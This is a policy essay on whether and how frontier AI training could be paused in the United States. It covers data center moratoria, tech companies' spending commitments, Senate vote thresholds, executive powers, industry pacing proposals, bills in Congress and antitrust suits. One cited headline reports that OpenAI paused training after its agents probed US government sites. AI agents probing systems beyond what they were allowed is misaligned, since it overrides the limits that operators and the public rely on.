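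The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people. Residents voted 325 to 105 against a measure that would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved large industrial projects. The measure would not have affected the data center that Applied Digital was already building there for Oracle to use. The mayor objected that the new rules would burden a small city and could apply to other businesses, according to Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*.

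Supporters of the measure attributed their loss to opposition from the mayor and the regional chamber of commerce, which joined a group of residents in paying for mailers. One organizer complained that officials had rewritten the ballot summary to make the proposal sound more burdensome, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). Harwood shows that a data center can have local defenders, but its voters were deciding on a review process rather than an outright ban like those on the ballot in some Ohio towns.

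Statewide candidates also campaigned against data centers. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers". The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine had called for a pause in construction, and Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated Governor Greg Abbott in Texas, had urged him to impose a moratorium. According to Ruddock, groups linked to a political committee with AI industry donors spent millions of dollars on the midterms and achieved little. She also cautioned that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race, but the results suggest that opposing data centers did not badly hurt these candidates.

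### What became of the local moratoria

Local moratoria had spread rapidly before the votes. By the end of June, communities had adopted more than 300 bans or moratoria since 2023, most of them in 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*). By October, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had one (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*). Local officials had mostly intended them to gain time to write development standards (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Some governments have since extended them. The Edmond, Oklahoma, city council voted 5 to 0 on November 9 to keep its moratorium until June 30, 2027 (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

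So far the moratoria have delayed little construction. SemiAnalysis checked them against individual projects and found about 21 gigawatts of planned data centers in the affected areas. It expected delays to only three projects, Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reported in October. Those three total about 2.3 gigawatts, or about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts due to open nationally in 2027. Most moratoria did not apply to the project's site, did not cover the permit the developer still needed, or would end before they could delay the work.

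Location is part of the reason. Most bans are in metropolitan areas, while more of the new facilities are going to rural ones, according to *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026). Timing also matters. In Trenton, Ohio, 80 percent of voters approved a ban that organizers hoped would keep out an 18-building Amazon campus, but the ban probably won't affect a four-building Amazon campus already under construction nearby. Voters in Ashville, Ohio, approved a measure to block a campus that was already under construction.

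State governments can delay much more. Abbott began a data center pause in Texas during the summer. In August, the energy research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the pause put 20 percent of planned American capacity at risk of delay, according to *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk* (Walton, 2026). The SemiAnalysis figures exclude this pause. On September 21, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to suspend all data center permits until the grid operator had audited the projects waiting to connect, according to *Texas (US) freezes data centre permits amid grid and resource concerns* (Enerdata, 2026).

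The Texas order did not stop everything it seemed to cover. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) says that two advocacy groups identified 35 permitting actions by state regulators in the weeks after Abbott ordered the moratorium. Like the Osprey's supporters, opponents of data centers may win a decision that officials do not carry out.

The backlash could affect data centers due in 2028 more than those due in 2027. Builders had already started about three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 leading states. Barkin and colleagues expected American companies to add about 62 gigawatts in 2028, most of which builders had not started by November 2026. They considered a long permit freeze in Texas the largest single risk to the building boom.

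### Unions, utilities and host towns

The building trades unions are the nearest equivalent to the auto workers who helped defend the Osprey. They represent electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers in every state and have generally supported data centers. Their members move from one project to the next, so a union can lose one site and still do well if construction continues elsewhere. A pause on training would hurt them if companies stopped expecting to need more computers and canceled their next data centers. Electricians who can build a data center can also build a factory or a power plant, so how hard the unions would resist probably depends on what other work was available. The F-35 similarly made it easier for Lockheed to accept the end of the F-22.

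A large new customer, such as a data center, can raise an electric utility's profits because state regulators generally let utilities earn a return on the power plants and lines they build. If the data center closed early or never opened, the utility's other customers might have to pay for equipment built to serve it. Utilities could therefore warn regulators, who are already under pressure over household bills, that a sudden pause would raise those bills. In Georgia, where data centers' effect on bills had become a campaign issue, Democrats won control of the elected utility commission in November for the first time since 1996.

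Towns with a data center are not reliable defenders either. Vantage Data Centers plans to build a $15 billion AI campus with OpenAI and Oracle in Port Washington, Wisconsin. In April, 66 percent of voters there supported a measure requiring a public vote before the city grants developers tax incentives above $10 million, according to Fox News. More residents may support the campus once it pays taxes. In 2026, though, few towns had come to depend on such revenue compared with the hundreds that had adopted moratoria.

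### Opposition to buildings and opposition to AI

Local hostility to data centers weakens any coalition that would defend frontier AI in Congress. Twenty-five states competed for the Superconducting Super Collider, and the 24 losers became less reliable supporters. With data centers, even the community that gets the project may turn against it. An AI company that proposes a data center in another district may therefore gain organized opponents there instead of another supporter in Congress. Some politicians in both parties have noticed this hostility. Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, supported a data center moratorium in her own state, and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a national one, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*.

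Yet the votes do not show support for pausing AI. Brookings reports that people's most common worries are the environment, costs and having technology companies in their "backyards". Someone who objects to noise or water use would also object to a data center that only streamed films. Developers can satisfy some of these voters by building elsewhere or offering better terms. In Perry, Ohio, for example, more than 87 percent of voters approved a measure that requires noise limits and financial commitments from data center developers before they receive local tax breaks.

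Some opposition to data centers goes beyond disputes over particular sites. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction, and many of them presumably had no project planned nearby. But the question was about construction, and a pause that stopped training but allowed inference would leave existing data centers running, with much the same noise and demand for power. Such a pause would probably reduce the number of new data centers, but voters angry about their electric bills might notice little improvement at first.

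Blocking a site does even less to stop training. According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 100,000 chips would use about 150 megawatts, just over half the 280 megawatts planned for Applied Digital's two buildings in Harwood. The 38 gigawatts due to open in 2027 could power about 250 clusters of that size. Even if companies now use several times as many chips for their largest models, they need only a few suitable sites. A company that lost a site could train in another state or abroad, or give training a larger share of the computers it already has. A national construction ban, which a bill in Congress would impose, would rule out only the move to another state.

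## The money committed to AI

Local opposition has delayed few data centers so far, and the companies behind them have promised to pay for many more. By late October 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). If training stopped, these companies would not need everything they had ordered. How hard they and their investors would fight a pause depends partly on how much they could cancel, resell or use for something else.

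### Leases, orders and debt

Bloomberg counted $1.3 trillion in leases that have not begun and $1.9 trillion in other orders for items such as chips, construction, equipment and energy. Some of these orders, such as content deals at Alphabet and Amazon, are unrelated to data centers. The companies report their figures differently, so outsiders cannot divide the $1.9 trillion precisely among chips, buildings and power. The count excludes debt and money already spent. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026), published in July, covers past spending.

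| Commitment | Amount | If training stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and buildings already paid for | More than $1 trillion | The money is gone, but the owners keep the assets |
| Chips on order, buildings under way, power contracts and other purchases | $1.9 trillion | Companies owe the money unless suppliers agree to cancel or delay |
| Leases that have not begun | $1.3 trillion | Companies owe rent, in some cases for 30 years |
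| Debt | Not in the count | Companies still have to repay it |

Some of these commitments are easier to escape than others. A company can resell chips it does not need, though they lose value as better ones come out. An unfinished data center is harder to sell, but its owner can complete it and use it for inference. Power contracts are probably the easiest to pass on, unless the power comes from a plant built for a single site, because other customers want electricity.

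In early August, Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) put the same five companies' future leases at $1.09 trillion, up about a fifth in less than three months.

One of these leases is for Hyperion, a data center that Meta is building in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own most of the project, which raised about $27 billion in bonds. Meta will start paying rent in 2029, which will help repay the bondholders. The first lease lasts only four years, but Meta can extend it to 20. If Meta leaves early, it has to compensate the bondholders for their losses, according to 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal analysis. If training stopped, Meta could use Hyperion for inference or pay to leave. The bondholders would have less reason than Meta's shareholders to fight a pause, at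 least while Meta could afford the compensation.

### The companies' finances

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Together, the four companies plan to spend up to about $740 billion. In February they had forecast about $650 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026).

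The spending has pushed Alphabet, Meta and Oracle into negative free cash flow, which means they spend more cash on operations and new assets than their businesses bring in. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* reported in July that Amazon's free cash flow was negative too. These companies have to borrow or draw on savings to keep building at this rate. If a pause let them cancel some construction, their cash flow would improve, and some shareholders might welcome that.

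OpenAI depends much more on outside money. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Its operating loss also grew, to $10.9 billion from $10.1 billion the quarter before (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). The Financial Times put the loss at $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic (Dina, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, 2026). The two OpenAI figures differ because the lower one leaves out $2.6 billion in stock-based pay (金融界, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, 2026).

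OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). In February it gave investors a target of about $600 billion for spending on computing, but a July presentation put the total at $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

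Anthropic is in a stronger position. Its October filing to sell shares to the public shows that it took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter and spent $5.6 billion on computing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists $131 billion in cash and about $800 billion in computing commitments, more than Forlini's headline figure. The cash would cover about a sixth of those commitments, and future sales or new investors would have to cover the rest.

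Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to Anthropic, own part of it and use its models. If a pause badly hurt Anthropic, all three could lose rental income and see their investments fall in value.

### How AI developers use their computers

A pause that allowed inference would leave many of the computers in use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between inference and R&D, which includes training. R&D had taken a larger share in 2024. At Anthropic, R&D took most of the computing budget in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

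Anthropic's share for inference may well have grown since then. In *AI*, a newsletter post on the filing, Parekh (2026) noted that Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was almost 15 times that of a year earlier, while its computing costs had only quadrupled.

The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, uses a small part of its research computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, including about $500 million on final runs. The rest paid for experiments, basic research and generating training data. A pause that banned only large final runs would therefore directly affect a small share of this computing, though many experiments would lose their purpose if no new model could follow.

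### An illustration with 100 units of computing

Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing and divides them as OpenAI did in 2025, with 50 for inference and 50 for research and training. If final training runs use a tenth of the research and training units, a pause that banned only those runs would idle 5 units at first. The company could still use the other 45 for safety research, making existing models cheaper to run, or preparing for the end of the pause. A pause that also stopped research could idle up to 50.

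Suppose all 50 become idle, and the developer offers them for inference. Before the pause, it sold 50 units for $1 each and earned $50. If its competitors do the same, the supply of inference doubles and the price falls. How far it falls depends on the elasticity of demand, or the percentage by which sales rise when the price drops by 1 percent. With a constant elasticity *e*, doubling the supply multiplies the price by 2^(−1/*e*):

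| Elasticity of demand | New price per unit | Income from 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (buyers respond weakly) | $0.25 | $25 |
| 1 | $0.50 | $50 |
| 2 (buyers respond strongly) | $0.71 | $71 |

If lower prices led buyers to purchase only a little more, the developers would together earn more by leaving the extra machines off. But a developer with many competitors could not keep prices high alone, so each would have a reason to sell whatever capacity it had.

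The effect on the whole market would be smaller, because many other companies use AI chips. The five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If they use 44 of every 100 units worldwide, half for research and training, and everyone else carries on as before, a pause would idle 22 units. Selling those units would increase the computing available for other uses from 78 units to 100. With the same three elasticities, the price would fall by 39, 22 or 12 percent, and the combined income from selling computing would fall by 22 percent, stay the same or rise by 13 percent.

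The evidence on demand is mixed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, seemed to be growing much faster than supply. OpenAI's revenue then rose almost 50 percent in a quarter when it cut prices, though it had also released better models. By early December, however, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. Idle training computers would have been easier to sell in June than in December.

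Stopping research would also save money. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (财联社, 2026) reports that about $19 billion of the spending went to research and development. Without that $19 billion expense, OpenAI would have lost about $2 billion instead of $21 billion.

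In practice the savings would be smaller, because OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing on long contracts. Epoch AI cites reports that the company spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing that year. If half of that went to research, OpenAI might still have owed about $8 billion of its research budget in rent. The loss would then have been about $10 billion, before any income from selling the idle capacity. A pause could therefore reduce a developer's current losses while removing much of the growth that investors were paying for.

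### Money spent, money owed and expected profits

Only the $1 trillion or more that companies have already spent on chips and buildings is sunk, though opponents of a pause could describe all of this money that way. The experiments on sunk costs suggest that citing the spent money could still be effective. The sounder argument would be that a pause would cause a future loss, because the chips are worth less if companies can't use them for training.

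Payments that companies still owe are not sunk in the same way, because the companies might renegotiate, resell or default. If a pause leaves a company's rent unchanged, it may still reduce the income that was supposed to pay that rent. For example, some of Anthropic's computing deals last as long as 20 years, while its revenue depends on customers who can leave much sooner.

When the government cancels a weapon, it usually pays the termination costs. If AI development were paused, private companies would owe most of these costs to one another unless the government chose to compensate them. Some contracts excuse a party when a new law makes it impossible to meet its obligations. That might not help an AI developer if inference remained legal, since the developer could still use the computers it had agreed to rent.

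The losses could also spread between companies. If a developer stopped paying its cloud provider, the provider would still owe money to its own landlord and lenders. Advisor Perspectives (2026) notes that some of the largest technology companies have promised to cover payments if weaker customers can't. Those promises protect lenders but also give strong companies a reason to oppose a pause that would otherwise mainly hurt weak ones.

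In November, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 25 times its annualized revenue of about $50 billion. Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion, roughly 21 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors would hardly pay such prices unless they expected much larger sales, and both companies expect better models to bring in those sales. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company warns that it will lose to rivals otherwise.

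If a pause led investors to value OpenAI at 10 times its revenue, its value would fall to $500 billion and its owners would lose $750 billion on paper, even if the company paid every bill. The lower valuation would soon have practical effects, because OpenAI pays its employees partly in stock and needs new investors to cover its losses. Raising $45 billion would mean selling about 9 percent of the company instead of 4 percent.

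Shareholders and employees of AI developers would have good reason to oppose a pause, and the companies have large lobbying budgets. Rockwell and its subcontractors had similar motives when they defended the B-1, but Carter's cancellation lost them only future orders from one customer. A long pause could make investors doubt an AI developer's whole business.

### The fall in AI shares

Shares in AI companies were already falling in late 2026, though there was no pause in frontier AI development. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5 percent on November 5, leaving it about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. On December 4 the Nasdaq closed slightly below its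 November 5 level. Investors worried about financing, about whether AI spending would pay off and about whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026).

A pause can look ruinous when the market is weak. If lenders are already nervous, a ban on training might lead them to stop lending to companies that could otherwise have survived. Opponents could also blame the pause for losses that began before it. But fear of economic damage does not always stop legislators from ending a program. The Senate voted to stop buying F-22s during a deep recession, despite warnings that thousands of jobs could be lost.

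A weak market can also slow AI development on its own, because raising money costs companies more when their share prices are low. In late October some investors were discussing a value of $1.5 to $1.7 trillion for Anthropic, down from earlier talk of $2 trillion, according to Parekh. Two weeks later the reported target was $1.4 trillion. OpenAI has put off selling shares to the public until 2027. These changes may have had other causes, such as Anthropic's slower growth, but they make it harder for both companies to finance their plans.

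In a market decline, companies that rely on new investors would probably have to slow down first. Alphabet had $126.8 billion in cash at the end of 2025 and could keep building through a long slump. Meta's finance chief told analysts in late October that the company expected to continue "investing aggressively". So a decline would probably leave fewer companies training frontier models before it stopped the training.

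Lower share prices do not reduce the rent companies have promised to pay. Some companies might resist a pause harder in a slump because they would be counting on revenue from new models to pay their bills. Others might accept a pause more readily if it also bound their competitors. A company that regrets its spending plans may keep following them only because it fears falling behind, and a shared limit would let it cut back without losing its position.

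### Lenders, pensions and economic growth

Much of the debt belongs to companies that could repay it without training another model. Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $10.9 billion to $46.5 billion during 2025, but Fortune (2026) calculated that its total obligations, including leases that had not begun, equaled about 3 percent of its market value. Investors have bought technology companies' bonds with terms of 30 or 40 years, and in some cases 100. Lenders take more risk when they finance a data center with one tenant or a company that is still losing money.

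Pension funds lend to technology companies and own their shares, often through index funds. If a pension fund kept 30 percent of its assets in American shares, and a third of those were in AI-related companies, a 30 percent fall in the AI-related shares would reduce its assets by 3 percent. Most funds could absorb such a loss, but it would give retirees and public employees a reason to care about a pause even if they lived far from any data center.

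The effect on economic growth is harder to estimate. The four largest spenders' plans for 2026 equal more than 2 percent of American output, which exceeds $30 trillion a year. But some of that spending is abroad, and much of the rest buys imported chips and servers. The Bureau of Economic Analysis subtracts imports when it calculates official growth figures because they are part of another country's output. Cutting $100 billion of spending on Taiwanese chips would therefore directly reduce American growth far less than cutting $100 billion of construction.

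A pause would also reduce construction gradually, because many owners would probably finish the data centers already under way and use them for inference. The larger decline would be in projects planned for 2028 and later. Economic growth could slow sooner if falling share prices led households to spend less, or if lenders cut off credit to companies outside the AI industry.

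## The attempts of 2026 to slow frontier AI

People and companies that have put money into AI have reasons to resist a pause, and they have an advantage that supporters of aircraft programs lacked. Those supporters had to win new money from Congress every year, but private investors and customers pay for most frontier AI, so training continues if Congress does nothing. In 2026, legislators, AI employees and the heads of several AI companies all tried to slow the work. By early December, Congress had passed no law to slow it, but two companies had stopped or delayed some of their own training.

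### How many votes each side needs

Most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators to overcome determined opposition, so 41 senators can block a pause even if the other 59, the whole House and the president want it. Forty-one senators could not have saved the Osprey, because its supporters needed majorities to pass a spending bill that funded it. Blocking that bill would have blocked the aircraft's money too.

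Three Senate votes against weapons would have fallen short under the higher requirement:

| Vote | For stopping | Against | Short of 60 by |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-1 production money, July 1977 | 59 | 36 | 1 |
| Leftover B-1 money, February 1978 | 58 | 37 | 2 |
| Seven more F-22s, July 2009 | 58 | 40 | 2 |

Some of these senators might have voted differently if 60 votes had been needed. But a pause bill with as many votes as Obama won against the F-22 would still fail.

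Congress can pass some tax and spending laws with simple majorities instead of 60 Senate votes, as it did with the 2025 law that gave the F/A-XX extra money. A tax on large training runs might qualify, but a ban probably would not. Supporters could also attach a pause to a bill that few members want to block, such as the yearly defense policy act. They would still need 60 votes, but opponents would have to hold up the whole bill to stop the pause.

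Slowing AI takes even more votes in Congress if the president opposes it. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so 34 senators could sustain a veto of a law to slow AI development. In September, Donald Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, according to Parekh, but they will be far from a two-thirds majority in either.

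Blocking power can also work against the industry. AI companies have wanted Congress to override state AI laws, for which they need 60 votes in the Senate. *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht's essay against a pause, notes that the coalition against overriding state laws held together because people with different aims can easily unite to stop a bill. If Congress passed a pause with no end date, 41 senators could block its repeal. A one-year pause would instead expire unless its supporters won again, as the Osprey's supporters had to.

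### What a president could do without Congress

A president who wanted a pause would have several existing powers to try, mostly from laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

| Power | Possible use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Restrict sales of chips and some AI technology abroad | A training run inside the United States is usually not an export |
| Emergency economic powers | Block deals with foreign investors, suppliers or customers | The deal must involve a foreign interest |
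| Defense Production Act | Require companies to report on their training | Reporting does not stop the training |
| Federal purchasing | Refuse to buy from a company that keeps training | Most of the companies' money is private |

Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to require reports on the largest training runs, and Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A president could also order companies to stop. But in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize private steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress, and an AI company could cite that decision to challenge the order.

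In June 2026 the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. This was nearly the reverse of the pause most advocates propose, because it interrupted the use of existing models and not the training of new ones. In a commentary, LawAI, which studies law and AI, criticized the use of "potentially legally questionable authorities" that were not designed for frontier AI and gave the affected company no due process. It urged Congress to replace them with a proper law as soon as possible.

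Unlike legislation, executive action can start quickly on one official's decision, and opponents then have to win in court or in Congress to end it. But it lasts only while a president wants it to, and Trump has shown little interest in a pause. His administration preferred agreements and voluntary testing, such as a White House accord on superintelligence that encouraged companies to admit outside evaluators.

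### The data center bill and the employees' letter

Public calls for a pause go back at least to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory announced a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded the AI company xAI the same year.

In the spring of 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centers. It would also restrict chip exports so companies could not easily build them abroad instead. Sanders had been warning the Senate about catastrophic risks from AI, but the bill also appealed to people worried about jobs, the environment and the power of large technology companies.

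Two Democratic senators, Mark Warner and John Fetterman, attacked the bill within hours. Leicht reports that they dismissed its premise in terms that included "idiocy" and "China First". Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, expressed sympathy with the sponsors' concerns. A bill that loses moderate Democrats on its first day has almost no chance of getting 60 votes, no matter how many Republicans like Hawley support it.

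The next attempt came from inside the industry. On July 28 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) listed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. The employees asked for less than the signers of the 2023 letter had, since a government could build the tools and never use them. But many of the employees would have to carry out a slowdown themselves, unlike most people who signed in 2023.

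The employees turned to the government partly because of competition. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), American AI leaders increasingly agreed that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no laboratory could slow down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, two companies may both prefer a shared slowdown to a race, yet each does best if it keeps going while the other slows, so each expects the other to keep going and both race. A rule that binds both companies removes this problem, whereas a promise by one company to slow down may only change which company leads.

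Some people wanted the companies to make the rule themselves. A September 4 letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. The letter presented the framework as an addition to government action, needed because AI was likely to advance faster than legislation. Such a framework would bypass the Senate, but competitors who agree to limit their work can violate antitrust law.

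### Amodei's call and his November plan

Amodei asked in June for a law requiring tests of frontier models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he thought Trump's executive order on AI should go further. On September 12 he asked the whole industry to slow down. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that democratic governments and industry control the pace together, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls.

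By that night, the heads of four companies had publicly supported him: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had argued against slowing down two days earlier. Nvidia sells the chips for both training and inference, so it would lose orders in a slowdown even if the AI developers kept their customers.

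The heads of AI companies asked for limits on their own work, which contractors had not done in the fights over weapons. Rockwell, for example, never asked Congress to slow the B-1. But the AI chiefs also asked for limits on their competitors, and some had more to gain from that than others. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI at the time and preparing to go public. He agreed that commercial competition made AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself.

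On November 30 Amodei followed with an outline for a law that would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarized its five parts:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess a frontier model when training or internal use begins, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Let the government or licensed testers block a release or internal training |
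| Embedded evaluators | Place outsiders in the laboratories, as bank supervisors work inside banks |
| Speed limit | Wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one |
| Pacing | Block training or deployment when safety and security have not kept up with ability |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) does not present his plan as a pause, and he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are large, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But the last part of his plan could stop a company's training until its safety work caught up, which would be a pause for that company under most definitions.

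Anthropic also took some of these steps itself. It delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to copy the model. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), more than 100 technical employees were moving from the teams that advance the frontier to projects such as alignment. The company kept selling its existing models but held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse.

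A six-week delay is short compared with the pauses some advocates want, but Amodei considers it a real sacrifice because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up half of it.

Anthropic's second step was a 14-day waiting period, during which it would not use a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a company trained four such models a year, its newest model would be off limits for this research for 56 days of the year under Anthropic's rule and 360 days under a 90-day rule. The longer rule would in effect keep the company one model behind in its own research. Researchers could still use the previous model under either rule, so the work would slow down without stopping.

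Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares, which had dipped below their offering price of $83 the week before, were up about 8 percent at $98.85 in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have expected the delays to be brief, but the rise does not support the fear that any slowdown would destroy an AI developer's value.

The political response was cooler. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that the proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic." David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Large companies can afford audits and evaluators more easily than small ones. But Amodei's proposed law would exempt companies well behind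 the frontier, so the main burden would fall on Anthropic and its closest rivals. Sacks' objection is strongest for companies about to reach the frontier.

### Three proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, negotiated a broad AI bill for months. Obernolte wanted to override state AI laws and had struggled to find a Democratic partner. LawAI reports that Trahan joined him partly because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. On July 23 they introduced the part about frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, with four more sponsors from both parties.

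By December, Trahan had revised the act, and two other major proposals had appeared. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsor or status | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan's revised bill | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
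| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act see the lack of fixed standards as a strength. The Foundation for American Innovation, a policy group, praised the original bill for leaving today's technical criteria out of the law because newer models would soon make them obsolete. The computing thresholds in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty have this problem. But a law without fixed standards leaves more to the regulator, who may block nothing if their superiors oppose a slowdown.

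Schiff's MONITOR Act would do the most to change what happens when officials fail to act. Today a company can release a model unless somebody stops it. Under the act, it would need the government's permission, so a government delay would also delay the release. AI developers would be in a position more like Boeing's before the F/A-XX award, waiting for a decision that officials could postpone. But the requirement applies only to release, so a company could in principle keep training while it waited.

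The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a pause. It would allow limits on the growth of capabilities, put government evaluators inside AI companies, and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to outsiders. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in the middle of 2028, when the companies might have built several more models.

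All three proposals would need 60 votes in the Senate before going to the president. The FRONTIER Act started with bipartisan support, which helps, but it may lose some of that support by dropping the override of state laws. Obernolte had wanted an override from the negotiations, and many AI companies would accept federal rules more readily if they replaced state ones. Amodei, by contrast, wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

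### Lawsuits for slowing down and for continuing

On September 18, less than a week after Amodei's call, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). A company may lawfully decide on its own to train less, but agreeing with rivals to do so could resemble a pact to limit supply. Replying favorably to an essay is weak evidence of such a pact, but the lawsuit still gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the talks that a shared slowdown would need.

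Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Another option is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defense and gives participants some protection from antitrust claims. A law requiring every developer to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem more simply, because companies would not need a private agreement.

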